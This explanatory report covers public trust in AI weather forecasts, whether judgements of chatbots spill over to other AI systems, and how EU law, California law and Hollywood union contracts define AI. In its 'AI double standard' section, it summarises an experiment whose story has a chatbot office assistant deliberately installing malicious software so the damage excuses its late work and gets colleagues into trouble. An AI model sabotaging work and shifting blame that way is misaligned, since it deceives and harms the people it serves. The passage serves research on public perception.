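Most of these worries are about particular ways a forecast could go wrong, rather than about AI in general. The forecasters were also strongly committed to giving the public the best forecast they could with whatever tools were available. One supported any technology, including AI, that would help the agency issue confident forecasts before dangerous weather so that people would take action. The forecasters' views also changed during the study.

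*Exploring NWS forecasters' assessment of AI guidance trustworthiness*, from a related project, came closer to testing the effect of the AI label. Researchers interviewed forecasters about prototype guidance on severe hail and on storm mode, which is how thunderstorms are organised (as isolated storms or in a line, for example). They prepared two versions of the interview materials. One mentioned AI throughout. The other mentioned it only at the end, so that forecasters could form an opinion of the guidance before they learned how it worked.

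The researchers concluded that forecasters decide whether to trust AI guidance gradually rather than automatically, so a strong immediate reaction to the word "AI" seems unlikely, at least among professionals. The word could still have a small effect, since interviews usually involve too few people to detect one.

Forecasters in the 2021 Spring Forecasting Experiment, part of a US programme that tests severe-weather products, evaluated machine-learning products in much the same way as more traditional ones. They wanted explanations of how the products behaved and thorough training in using them. People who take part in such experiments may be unusually open to new technology, and they have expertise that the public lacks. Even so, their answers fit Pope's explanation better than they fit a general dislike of AI.

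### How accurate the forecasts are

Whether the public is right to be sceptical depends on how well AI models forecast the weather. In 2023 Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, became the first global AI model to outperform ECMWF's leading physics-based system in forecasts several days ahead (Chang, 2025). It was also orders of magnitude faster.

The BBC's *Tech giants unleash AI on weather forecasts* describes a later comparison in which Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet were less accurate than ECMWF's physics-based forecast, while Google's GraphCast, ECMWF's AIFS and Microsoft's Aurora were more accurate. This need not contradict the earlier result, because a model can be better at one quantity, such as temperature, and worse at another, such as wind. The BBC notes that the ranking could change quickly. None of the models, AI or physics-based, gave forecasts considered to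 be of much use ten days ahead.

Average accuracy is not the best guide to how a model handles dangerous weather. Andrew Charlton-Perez and colleagues compared leading AI and physics-based forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which hit north-west Europe in November 2023. According to SASIP's *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2024), the two kinds of forecast were essentially indistinguishable in the storm's track and air pressure pattern, but the AI models substantially underestimated the peak winds near the ground, which caused the most severe damage. People relying on such a forecast would know that a storm was coming but have too little reason to prepare for it.

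Training may partly explain this, since models that minimise average squared error tend to smooth out extremes. Ciarán is only one storm, and the models in that study were early ones. Newer models that produce many separate forecasts, such as GenCast, avoid much of the smoothing. But Cambridge Zero, the University of Cambridge's climate initiative, reports from a workshop that machine-learning models have a smaller advantage over physics-based ones in extreme weather, and may have none in some circumstances. Developers have typically built the models to reproduce usual weather well, which helps keep them stable.

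A good average can hide this problem. Suppose an old model has an average error of 1 unit on 360 ordinary days and 2 units on five stormy days. A new model reduces the error on ordinary days to 0.9 but raises it to 3 on stormy days. Over the whole year, the new model's average error is about 8% lower, but its error is 50% higher on stormy days, when people most need accurate forecasts.

Meteorologists are still working out how to check for such weaknesses. Brocker (2026) writes that AI forecasts are clearly very promising on simple overall measures, but that researchers are only beginning to understand when they are useful. It is also unclear how much the established methods of checking forecasts need to change for AI models. A physics-based model and an AI model with the same average error may make different kinds of mistakes, and the standard scores reflect long experience with the mistakes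 of physics-based models.

How well AI forecasts have performed also depends on how far ahead they go. In forecasting the season ahead, a machine-learning model called ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, performed almost as well as existing methods and needed much less computing power, according to the Met Office's *Machine learning model demonstrates promising seasonal forecasting capability*. RSS explains that next week's weather depends mostly on conditions now, whereas the climate 30 years ahead depends more on slowly changing influences, such as the heat stored in the oceans and the carbon dioxide in the air. A model's success with next week's weather is therefore weak evidence that its climate predictions are accurate.

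Where people live also matters. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, found that AI has improved forecasts significantly more for wealthy regions than for the vulnerable populations that most need accurate early warnings. People in poorer countries could therefore have good reason to be less impressed by AI forecasts than people in Britain.

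### Trust compared with performance

The British public's opinion doesn't match this record very well. On average measures, the best AI models have equalled or beaten physics-based ones, yet far more people thought physics-based forecasts were accurate. Scepticism has more support for severe weather, where the AI models' advantage is smaller and some have underestimated damaging winds. But the Met Office gives the same rounded figures for daily and severe weather, 78% for physics-based forecasts and 45% for AI. People apparently doubted AI forecasts about as much for daily weather, where the models are stronger, as for severe weather.

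This pattern suggests that respondents weren't judging from knowledge of how the models perform. They may have had little information about AI forecasts, as Pope argues, but the pattern would also fit a dislike of anything labelled AI. Their answers weren't simply wrong, because the survey asked about forecasts that "could be generated" with AI in the future, and nobody yet knows how accurate those will be.

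McGovern and colleagues warn that when trust in AI is low, people may ignore or misread AI-based forecasts and warnings. They add that AI brings its own uncertainties on top of the weather's, which makes a forecast harder to explain. Existing warnings set a high standard. In a survey after the Met Office issued a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, 96% of respondents in the area said they were aware of it, and 97% of those said they had taken action, which is about 93% of all respondents there.

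We can't use the 40% who said they would be confident using AI forecasts to estimate how much less people would respond to a warning if it mentioned AI. Respondents were thinking about forecasts in general, not deciding what to do about an approaching heatwave. Experiments with policy messages found that an AI label made a text seem less accurate but had little effect on whether it persuaded people. Weather warnings might work similarly, since a person who doubts a warning may still close the curtains and drink more water because both are easy. Evacuating a house is much harder, so doubts about the source could matter more there.

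### Invented towns on a weather map

People who distrust "AI forecasts" might also be thinking of mistakes that have nothing to do with predicting the weather. In January 2026, news outlets reported that the US National Weather Service had published a map with place names invented by a generative AI tool. An image generator can easily make this mistake, because it produces pictures that look like maps without having to copy the names from a real one. A forecasting model such as AIFS couldn't have made it, because it computes quantities such as temperature and wind, not place names.

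But the public sees the forecast and the map together. A resident who notices a town on the map that doesn't exist may wonder whether anyone checked the wind speed printed beside it. That would be a sensible question about the agency's procedures, even if the forecast was sound.

"AI-generated forecast" could mean that AI produced the prediction or that it wrote the text. Bell's *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data* reports that human meteorologists draft all of the Met Office's nearly 300 written weather products, and that the agency has been testing whether AI could take over some of this work. The text generated in its Shipping Forecast trial was often inaccurate, so a sailor could receive an accurate prediction in an inaccurate bulletin.

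The two kinds of error also call for different checks. An editor with an atlas can quickly find an invented town, and a meteorologist can compare a bulletin with the data behind it before publication. Meteorologists have to compare a model's forecasts with measurements from many storms to discover that it underestimates storm winds.

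## Do judgements of one kind of AI spread to the others?

Spillover occurs when a judgement about one system spreads to another because both are "AI". For example, someone who has watched a chatbot invent a court case might then doubt another organisation's flood forecast. Someone who finds an invented town on a weather map has much more reason to doubt the forecast beside it, because the same agency published both. Spillover can also be favourable, for instance if a helpful chatbot makes someone readier to accept AI in a hospital.

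### How a label could carry a judgement

Most people have no direct evidence about a flood model, so they rely on what they know about things of its kind. They form an impression of one system, remember it as a fact about the category, and apply it to the next system in that category. This is often sensible, as when a child who has touched one hot stove is careful with the next. But the inference is less reliable when the things in a category differ greatly, and "AI" covers both a hail classifier and a program that writes poems.

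An impression should spread further if people think the members of the category are alike. Psychologists have long found that people see groups they don't belong to as more uniform than their own. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people see algorithms this way too. In one experiment, people rated the similarity of the algorithms that different agencies and states use for tasks such as calculating benefits at 5.60 out of 7, and the similarity of the human employees who do the same work at 4.46.

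Trust in a flood model could also fall after a chatbot's failure for reasons unrelated to the label. A story about the failure might make people suspicious of all computers, or simply put them in a bad mood. Researchers could check this by giving some people the story and others a neutral one, then describing the same flood model to everyone as either "AI" or "a statistical model":

spillover through the label = fall in trust in "AI" − fall in trust in "a statistical model"

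If the story lowered trust by 0.6 points under the first name and 0.2 under the second, the name would account for 0.4 points. Existing studies have made only parts of this comparison.

### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

The most suggestive evidence from outside the laboratory comes from two surveys of adults in Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and another 1,488 in July and August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the surveys. By the second, 96% of respondents had heard of it and 45% had tried it.

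Both surveys defined AI as software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions. The examples included voice assistants, self-driving cars, shopping recommendations and facial recognition, but not ChatGPT or image generators. The definition explicitly excluded fictional machines such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films.

Respondents then considered seven decisions: identifying fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing someone for a job interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. Organisations could use predictive models for all of these, and used them for several long before ChatGPT. For each decision, respondents said how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make it and how much control a human should keep. The table averages their answers across all seven.

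| Answer | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI decision is "not acceptable at all" | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| An AI decision is "definitely acceptable" | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human should decide, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI should decide, with a human checking | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI should decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Opinion shifted mainly towards the strongest disapproval, since the share who found AI decisions "rather" unacceptable barely changed. In 2023, two-thirds of people still wanted humans and AI to share the work.

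Average acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven decisions according to the study's summary, and for five according to its results section. Outright rejection grew markedly even for identifying fake news and setting insurance premiums, two of the more accepted uses. People also wanted more human control over insurance premiums and loans. Hiring was a partial exception, because the share who would let AI choose candidates with a human checking rose slightly, from 17.7% to 20.1%, while support for this arrangement fell for the other decisions. Acceptance was lowest in both surveys for hiring, ending therapy and releasing prisoners, so it had less room to fall for these decisions.

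Spillover from chatbots would explain this pattern well. The definition and the decisions stayed the same, and OpenAI's release of a chatbot did not make a model that predicts loan repayment less reliable. The timing also matches a shift in US opinion, where the share of people more concerned than excited about AI jumped between December 2022 and summer 2023.

But the surveys can't prove it. Each survey had different respondents. Baumann and colleagues weighted both samples to match the Swiss population by age, gender, language, education and politics, but the samples may have differed in other ways. There was also no comparison group, because everyone in Switzerland lived through the same 17 months. News coverage of AI grew enormously in that period, and some of it may have dealt with biased hiring programs or unfair loan decisions, which would give people a direct reason to object to those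 uses. If the researchers had also asked about decisions by a fixed formula, a similar fall in acceptance would have pointed to a wider distrust of automated decisions.

The changes also differed between language groups. The share of French speakers who wanted only a human to decide on ending a patient's therapy rose from 30% to 56%, while among German speakers it rose from 28% to 32%. Both groups could use the same ChatGPT, so its arrival alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that French-language and German-language media may have presented AI differently.

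Respondents may also have ignored the definition. Someone asked in 2023 about an AI system that diagnoses patients might have imagined typing symptoms into ChatGPT. That person would be judging a chatbot, perhaps sensibly, rather than applying their opinion of chatbots to a diagnostic model. Baumann and colleagues accept that they can't be sure everyone had the same kind of system in mind.

### From one government algorithm to the next

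Experiments can include the comparison group that was missing in Switzerland. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants in total, on what people infer when a government algorithm fails. In the first, 205 Americans read an article based on a real case in Arkansas, where an algorithm had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half of them read a version that blamed a person instead. Participants then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would miscalculate.

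On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the Kentucky algorithm 5.32 and the Kentucky employee 4.84. The researchers call this tendency to generalise an algorithm's failure more than a person's "algorithmic transference". They found gaps of about half a point in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked in technology. In another experiment, people who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised just as much as low scorers. Discomfort with new technology made more difference. Among people who were fairly comfortable with it, the gap was too small to be significant.

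In these experiments everyone read about a failure, so a higher rating for the second algorithm could mean that people already expected algorithms to make more mistakes, whatever happened in Arkansas. To address this, Longoni and colleagues told everyone in some experiments that between 35% and 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate, so that people would start from similar expectations. In one of these experiments, they also told some participants that different contractors train the states' algorithms, which therefore have very little in common. That lowered the rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. If people had just thought algorithms were bad at the job, learning that the algorithms differ should have had much less effect.

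This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to judge AI systems separately, because the correction took one sentence. But the sentence was strongly worded, and participants gave their ratings immediately after reading it.

Human oversight also seemed to stop the spread. When the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision, its rating was 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm that decided alone. But the researchers also gave participants different labels for the two, calling the algorithm that decided alone "artificial intelligence" and the one that assisted a person "augmented intelligence". Oversight is a good reason to expect fewer mistakes, so it probably explains most of the difference, but the experiment can't rule out an effect of the label.

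This spread could lead families to go without money they are entitled to. In one sample, 201 people who had young children or were expecting one read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person in one state. They then said how likely they would be to claim family benefits from a different state, which used an algorithm if they had read about an algorithm and a person if they had read about a person. Those in the algorithm group said they would be less likely to claim, by about one point out of seven.

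### The AI double standard

Longoni and colleagues studied mistakes, while Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied misconduct in *The AI Double Standard*. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version of the story, the assistant downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse its late work, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it followed the rules and downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of that kind in general, were to behave immorally.

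The second experiment, with 684 people, differed from the first in three ways. The assistant now had a name, Ezal, which earlier participants had found neither especially human nor especially machine-like. People rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general" instead of assistants. Everyone rated both groups, whichever kind of assistant they had read about. The table shows how likely people thought each group was to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

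| Group rated | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, sabotage by one assistant damaged the reputation of its whole group, whether AIs or humans, and the difference in damage between the two groups could have been due to chance. In the second, sabotage by an AI still damaged the reputation of AIs in general, but sabotage by a human did not significantly change opinions of humanity. The AI's sabotage also reduced how much people thought AIs in general deserve moral concern, from 4.28 to 3.65, while the corresponding fall for humans was not significant.

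The double standard is in how much people's opinions changed. But even after reading about an AI that committed sabotage, they thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally.

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as similar to one another and humans as varied. They also suggest that people don't yet have settled expectations of AI, which could produce the same spillover without any prejudice. Someone who has known hundreds of people learns almost nothing about humanity from one dishonest employee, but a single story may noticeably add to what they know about AI. If so, spillover should weaken as people gain experience with AI. The second experiment made three changes at once, so it can't show which of them protected humanity's reputation.

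Asking everyone about both groups also let the researchers check whether the story had merely made people gloomier, which should have lowered their opinions of both groups. The results held after adjusting for this, so a bad mood doesn't explain the effect. But the researchers never varied the name of the group, so the experiment can't show whether people would have spread the blame as widely among "computer programs".

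### Favourable spillover

People who use chatbots might also carry good impressions to other AI systems. The largest study of this possibility is *Changes in public perception of AI in healthcare after exposure to ChatGPT* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed about 5,900 people before ChatGPT's launch and again afterwards about the benefits and risks of AI in healthcare. Before the launch, 40% saw more benefits than risks, 37% were unsure and 3% saw more risks.

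By the second survey, 20% had used ChatGPT. Among people who had been unsure, users had about 3.2 times the odds of non-users of now seeing more benefits. For example, if 20% of the non-users had made this change, about 45% of the users would have. Users who already had an opinion were also less likely to become unsure.

Following the same people improves on the Swiss method, but nobody assigned them to use ChatGPT. Those who tried it may have been more curious or better informed, and might have become more positive about medical AI anyway. HealthManagement.org's *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* notes that broader scepticism grew over the same period. A later study, *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026), is also correlational. It linked chatbot use to seeing less risk in automated medical decisions, but familiarity to seeing more.

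The evidence from random assignment is less clear. The University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to do a set of tasks with or without ChatGPT. Afterwards, the group with ChatGPT thought AI more helpful to themselves and to society, and was less inclined to want the government to restrict it. This looks like favourable spillover from one chatbot to AI in general, but people who had just used ChatGPT may well have been thinking of it when they answered questions about "AI".

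*First Interactions with Generative Chatbots Shape Local but Not Global Sentiments* avoided that problem by asking about AI in specific fields, namely medicine, recruitment and government. In April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot, the researchers had some of their 220 participants talk briefly with one. Those people feared the chatbot less and enjoyed it more, but as the title indicates, their feelings about AI more broadly did not change in the same way.

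The sample was small. With two equal groups of 110, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and it often misses smaller ones. Longoni and colleagues' first experiments found effects of about 0.35, so spillover of that size could have gone unnoticed. A short, pleasant conversation may also be too weak a test, because people hear about chatbots for months and may mostly remember the alarming stories.

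### How different can the systems be?

Most of this evidence concerns similar systems. The algorithms in Arkansas and Kentucky did the same job, and even the experts who know that agencies buy different software might reasonably expect them to share some faults. Manoli and colleagues' first experiment tested whether judgements of one chatbot spread to other chatbots. In their second, participants rated "AIs, in general", but not any particular system of another kind.

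Spillover between tasks is clearest when one system does them all. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The assistant's accuracy varied by task. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher than others' at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. These estimates affected how often they accepted its answers.

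The researchers expected rational users to judge each task afresh, but some carry-over seems reasonable. An assistant that corrects grammar well probably comes from a competent developer, which is weak evidence that it can also plan a trip. This reasoning gives little support for judging a weather model by a chatbot when a different organisation built the weather model, trained it on different data and tested it against measurements.

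*One Bad Apple*, a short conference paper by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), looked at more distant systems. According to Biswas and colleagues, people who saw one algorithm perform badly at a prediction task became less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing spillover between different scientific tools, but the tasks were all forecasts or classifications, so it doesn't show that anyone would blame a forecasting model for a chatbot's mistakes.

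None of these studies measured whether a chatbot's failure reduces trust in a scientific model such as GraphCast, or whether admiration for a flood model improves opinions of chatbots. The second question matters when companies cite climate benefits in defence of AI as a whole.

Surveys about scientists weakly suggest that the label affects trust in the people who build such models. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that Americans rated AI scientists at 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists. A researcher who trains a neural network to predict rainfall could accurately use either title. But respondents may have taken "AI scientists" to mean people who work on chatbots, in which case they were judging a different group of researchers.

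More than two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, most Americans still accepted a role for AI in weather forecasting, which suggests that any spillover from chatbots has limits. Acceptance might have been even higher without chatbots, but Pew has no earlier results from the same question to compare with.

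## Where do laws and contracts draw the line?

People can apply their opinion of one AI system to another without deciding what AI is, but lawmakers and union negotiators have to define it because their definition determines who must follow a rule. Some have defined AI broadly enough to include both flood models and chatbots, while others have written separate rules for generative AI.

### One definition for forecasts and chatbots

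The European Union and California both use versions of a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its members approved the current wording in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) published a memorandum explaining it. On its website, the OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system must also have objectives, stated or unstated. Systems can differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after release.

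Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has nearly the same wording. The main difference is that autonomy and adaptiveness appear in the definition's main sentence. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, reads each part. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The table applies the Commission's reading to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's learned model of the global weather, and to a chatbot.

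| Part of the definition | GraphCast | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on computer chips | Runs on computer chips |
| Some autonomy | Computes a forecast that nobody specified in advance | Writes an answer that nobody specified in advance |
| May adapt after release (optional) | Can stay fixed and still qualify | Can stay fixed and still qualify |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Keep the average squared error low | Predict the next token, then satisfy human raters |
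| Infers how to generate outputs | Learned from about 40 years of reconstructed weather | Learned from very large amounts of text |
| Type of output | Predictions | Mainly content |
| Can influence an environment | A forecast can lead a city to close its roads | An answer can change what a reader does |

Both systems meet every condition. The Commission notes that, technically, content can be understood as a sequence of predictions or decisions, which is how a language model produces an essay. It explains that EU lawmakers listed content separately because generative AI systems so often produce it, though the lawmakers did not define those systems as a separate kind.

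The Act distinguishes AI from other software mainly by whether it "infers". Suppose an engineer forecasts tomorrow's river level by multiplying the rainfall by one number, multiplying the level upstream by another, and adding the results. If she chose both numbers from experience, the program only carries out a rule that a person wrote, and the Act's preamble excludes such programs. If a computer fitted the numbers to 20 years of records, the program learned from data and appears to qualify. The law could treat the two programs differently even if they contained the same numbers and made identical forecasts, because the Commission takes "infers how" to refer to the way people build a system.

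A program that doesn't learn from data can still qualify if it reasons from knowledge that experts have written down. The definition therefore includes early expert systems for medical diagnosis, the kind of technology that companies sold as AI in the 1980s.

### What the European Commission excludes

Read literally, Article 3(1) would cover much of ordinary statistics, so the European Commission lists several kinds of software that it considers too simple to count as AI, including spreadsheets, databases and programs that only describe or display data.

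Two of the Commission's examples of systems outside the definition come from weather forecasting. One is a physics-based forecast that uses machine learning to approximate processes such as turbulence or the behaviour of cloud droplets, so that the simulation runs faster. The other is a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's.

The Commission's guidance doesn't mention any weather model that learned the whole forecast from data. GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS differ from both of its examples because they replace the equations of the atmosphere instead of speeding up part of the calculation, and they are far more accurate than a simple average, so they are probably AI systems under the Act. Blended models could be difficult to classify. A weather agency could replace the components of its physics-based model with learned ones one at a time, starting with the clouds,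 and the Commission gives no threshold at which the forecast would become AI.

Regression is even harder to classify. The Commission excludes systems that improve or approximate well-established optimisation methods, and gives "linear or logistic regression methods" as examples of those methods. This is confusing because regression is a way of fitting a model to data, not an optimisation method. The passage could exclude every regression model, or only software that speeds up the fitting.

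The Commission's reasoning supports the broader exclusion. It writes that these models can infer but don't go beyond "basic data processing", and that long-established use may be a sign of this. Meteorologists have used logistic regression for decades, so a simple hail classifier based on it would easily count as established. But the Commission also counts supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, as an AI technique, and logistic regression is a standard example of supervised learning.

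Official guidance incorporates the AI effect when it treats long use as evidence that something isn't AI. A method can then fall outside the legal category because it has become familiar, even if it still works the same way.

The Commission's guidelines also exclude chess programs that search through possible moves and score the positions with rules written in advance. Deep Blue would therefore probably not count as AI, and IBM said in 1997 that it wasn't. Yet the same guidelines list searching among the operations that knowledge-based AI systems use to reason.

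Another exclusion, based on results, covers systems whose "performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. Under a literal reading, a neural network that predicted prices no better than a historical average would not be AI, but would become AI if its accuracy improved. The Commission probably meant to exclude simple benchmarks, such as always predicting the average, but its wording excludes more than that.

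Lawyers who advise companies have complained about this uncertainty. The law firm Reed Smith, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, calls the guidelines helpful but not practical enough for organisations to assess their own position with legal certainty. Companies that make mistakes could be fined up to 7% of their annual worldwide turnover for prohibited practices and 3% for breaching the rules on high-risk systems, according to *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), an article on the draft guidelines from the legal blog Data Protection Report.

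### Duties that depend on use

Most AI systems face few duties under the EU AI Act because its main duties apply to particular uses. The Act bans some practices and classes other uses as high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of high-risk areas. A predictive model that assesses loan applicants can therefore face stricter rules than a chatbot that writes poems.

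The same program can carry different duties depending on how it is used. A flood model that supplies a public forecast would normally not count as high-risk. It might if a water company made it a safety component of the system that runs the water supply, because lawmakers put such components on the high-risk list.

The Act's separate chapter on general-purpose AI models bears more directly on chatbots. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, as the language models behind the main chatbots do. The category depends on that range rather than on technique, so GenCast, which is generative but only forecasts weather, wouldn't qualify.

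The other set, in Article 50(2), concerns synthetic content. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. This is close to a rule for generative AI, but it depends on the type of output, so it applies to a chatbot's essay but not to GraphCast's table of temperatures. SteamCast, the hail forecasting system that researchers built from an image generator, is harder to classify because it produces radar images. If someone offered it in the EU, a literal reading might require them to mark those images, although forecasters would already know that images of the next half hour aren't photographs.

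### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but didn't change the definition in Article 3(1). It mostly changed who has duties and when those duties begin. The rules for high-risk uses such as credit assessment will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

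Lawmakers also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The new wording focuses on components that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger either. A system that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as having a safety function just because the product is regulated.

The rules on generated content took effect sooner. Companies whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking synthetic content, while newer systems had to comply from the start. A new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, also took effect on 2 December. It applies if the provider intends the system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An image generator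 built for other purposes remains legal if it has adequate safeguards, so even this ban restricts a use of the technique rather than the technique itself.

The Act originally required everyone who provides AI systems or uses them professionally to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Under an amendment, they now have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. This duty has no exception for low-risk systems, although the European Commission wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of AI systems would face no regulatory requirements. A weather company that uses only a learned rainfall model would have to do something to support its staff's understanding of AI, though probably not much.

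The European Union also formally distinguished generative AI from other machine learning in a new annex of codes for the organisations that check high-risk systems before they go on sale. These organisations use the codes to state which kinds of system they are applying to assess. One group of codes covers machine learning "excluding generative AI and general-purpose AI systems", another covers generative AI, and others cover rule-based systems and emerging technologies such as AI agents.

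The annex's classification codes help match systems with people competent to test them. This is a sensible reason to distinguish techniques, because someone who can test a loan model may not know how to test a chatbot. A system's code doesn't make it high-risk. The annex doesn't define generative AI, and GenCast is still hard to place because it is a generative model that works on tables of measurements.

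### California's definition of generative AI

Some laws cover only generative AI. California's Assembly Bill 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train it. As passed, the law defines AI in terms close to the OECD's, and generative AI as AI that can produce synthetic content, such as text, images, video or audio, that imitates the structure and characteristics of its training data.

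A chatbot clearly qualifies, since it produces text that resembles the text it learned from. A regression-based flood model doesn't, because it turns a few measurements into a river level or a probability. GenCast produces artificial states of the atmosphere that resemble the reconstructed weather it learned from, but whether a table of temperatures and winds is "content" is debatable, because the law lists text, images, video and audio only as examples.

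The law's definition doesn't mention authorship, and its exemptions, which include systems used only to operate aircraft, don't cover weather forecasting. The law's purpose suggests a narrower reading, because a summary of training data can help writers and artists find out whether a company has used their work, and the temperatures in GenCast's archive have no author. GenCast's developers could comply easily, since they have already described their training data.

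### The Hollywood writers' contract

After a long strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, reached an agreement with the studios that includes an article on generative AI (WGA, 2023). The two sides acknowledged that definitions vary, but agreed that the term generally means AI that "learns patterns from data and produces content", and named ChatGPT, Llama, MidJourney and Dall-E as examples.

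The writers' contract excluded "traditional AI", such as the technologies used for computer-generated imagery and visual effects, and those programmed for operational and analytical work. Studios had used computer graphics for decades, so the exclusion kept the contract from covering established tools in other departments.

The distinction is less clear in technical terms. Some visual-effects software now uses machine learning to fill in the background after an artist removes an object from a shot. It learns patterns from data and produces content, but it is also a visual-effects tool. The contract doesn't specify whether all such tools count as traditional or only the older kinds. This matters little to screenwriters, because their main protections concern written material.

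The contract's most basic protection applies equally to traditional and generative AI. The parties agreed that neither is a person, so neither can be a writer, and nothing either produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for a writer's work.

If a studio gives a writer an unpublished screenplay produced by generative AI and asks for a rewrite, it must disclose where the screenplay came from and pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, as if the writer had started with nothing. Without this rule, a studio could generate a rough script and offer the writer only a rewriting fee. If a second writer then revises the first writer's version, the studio can pay that person the minimum for a rewrite.

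A program that assembled stories from human-written templates might not be covered by these provisions, because it wouldn't learn from data. This gap probably matters little in practice, since few studios would want the program's scripts.

Under the 2023 WGA agreement, studios may not require writers to use a generative AI program to write, but they may require them to use one that only checks scripts for plagiarism or possible copyright infringement. This example is odd because detecting plagiarism is an analytical task, which the definition appears to classify as traditional AI. The negotiators may have been thinking of a detector built on a large language model, which would use generative technology for an analytical task, but their definition doesn't distinguish between a program's technology and its use.

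### Whether later contracts kept the line

The Writers Guild of America's 2026 agreement with the studios changes only one paragraph of the article on generative AI (WGA, 2026). Studios must now notify the guild if another company pays them for a licence to train a commercial generative AI system on writers' work. The 2023 definition, which excludes traditional AI, remains in force until May 2030.

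Directors took a different approach in the same year. The Directors Guild of America's guide *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) summarises their new provision as "footage is footage", meaning the director is in charge of it whether a camera, a computer or another technology creates it. Nobody has to decide whether a visual-effects tool is traditional or generative, because the director's authority is the same either way.

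For actors, the important question is whether a system replaces a person. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, describes the 2026 agreement with the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, in *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. Under the agreement, a studio that wants to use an AI-generated "synthetic performer" in a role a human would otherwise play must go through a bargaining process.

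Video games show why performers might still want to name the technique. Game developers have long used procedural generation, in which algorithms create material that a designer would otherwise make by hand. SAG-AFTRA (2025), in a comparison of proposals from its talks with game companies, describes procedural generation as a broad term that covers some kinds of changing dialogue. The union's proposed contract language concerned "real-time generation", meaning performances that generative AI creates during play. A rule about all procedural generation could have covered games that choose between lines an actor has already recorded.

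### Three systems under six definitions

The next table applies these definitions to a regression-based flood model, a learned global weather model and a chatbot. None of the laws or contracts mentions either of the first two, so their entries are interpretations of the wording.

| Definition or rule | Regression-based flood model | Learned global weather model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
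| EU AI Act, Article 3(1), wording alone: AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 3(1) as the Commission reads it: AI system | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2): synthetic content | No | No, if the output is only numbers | Yes |
| California, Assembly Bill 2013: generative AI | No | Unclear, especially for GenCast | Yes |
| Writers' contract: generative AI | No | Probably not, because forecasting is analytical work | Yes |

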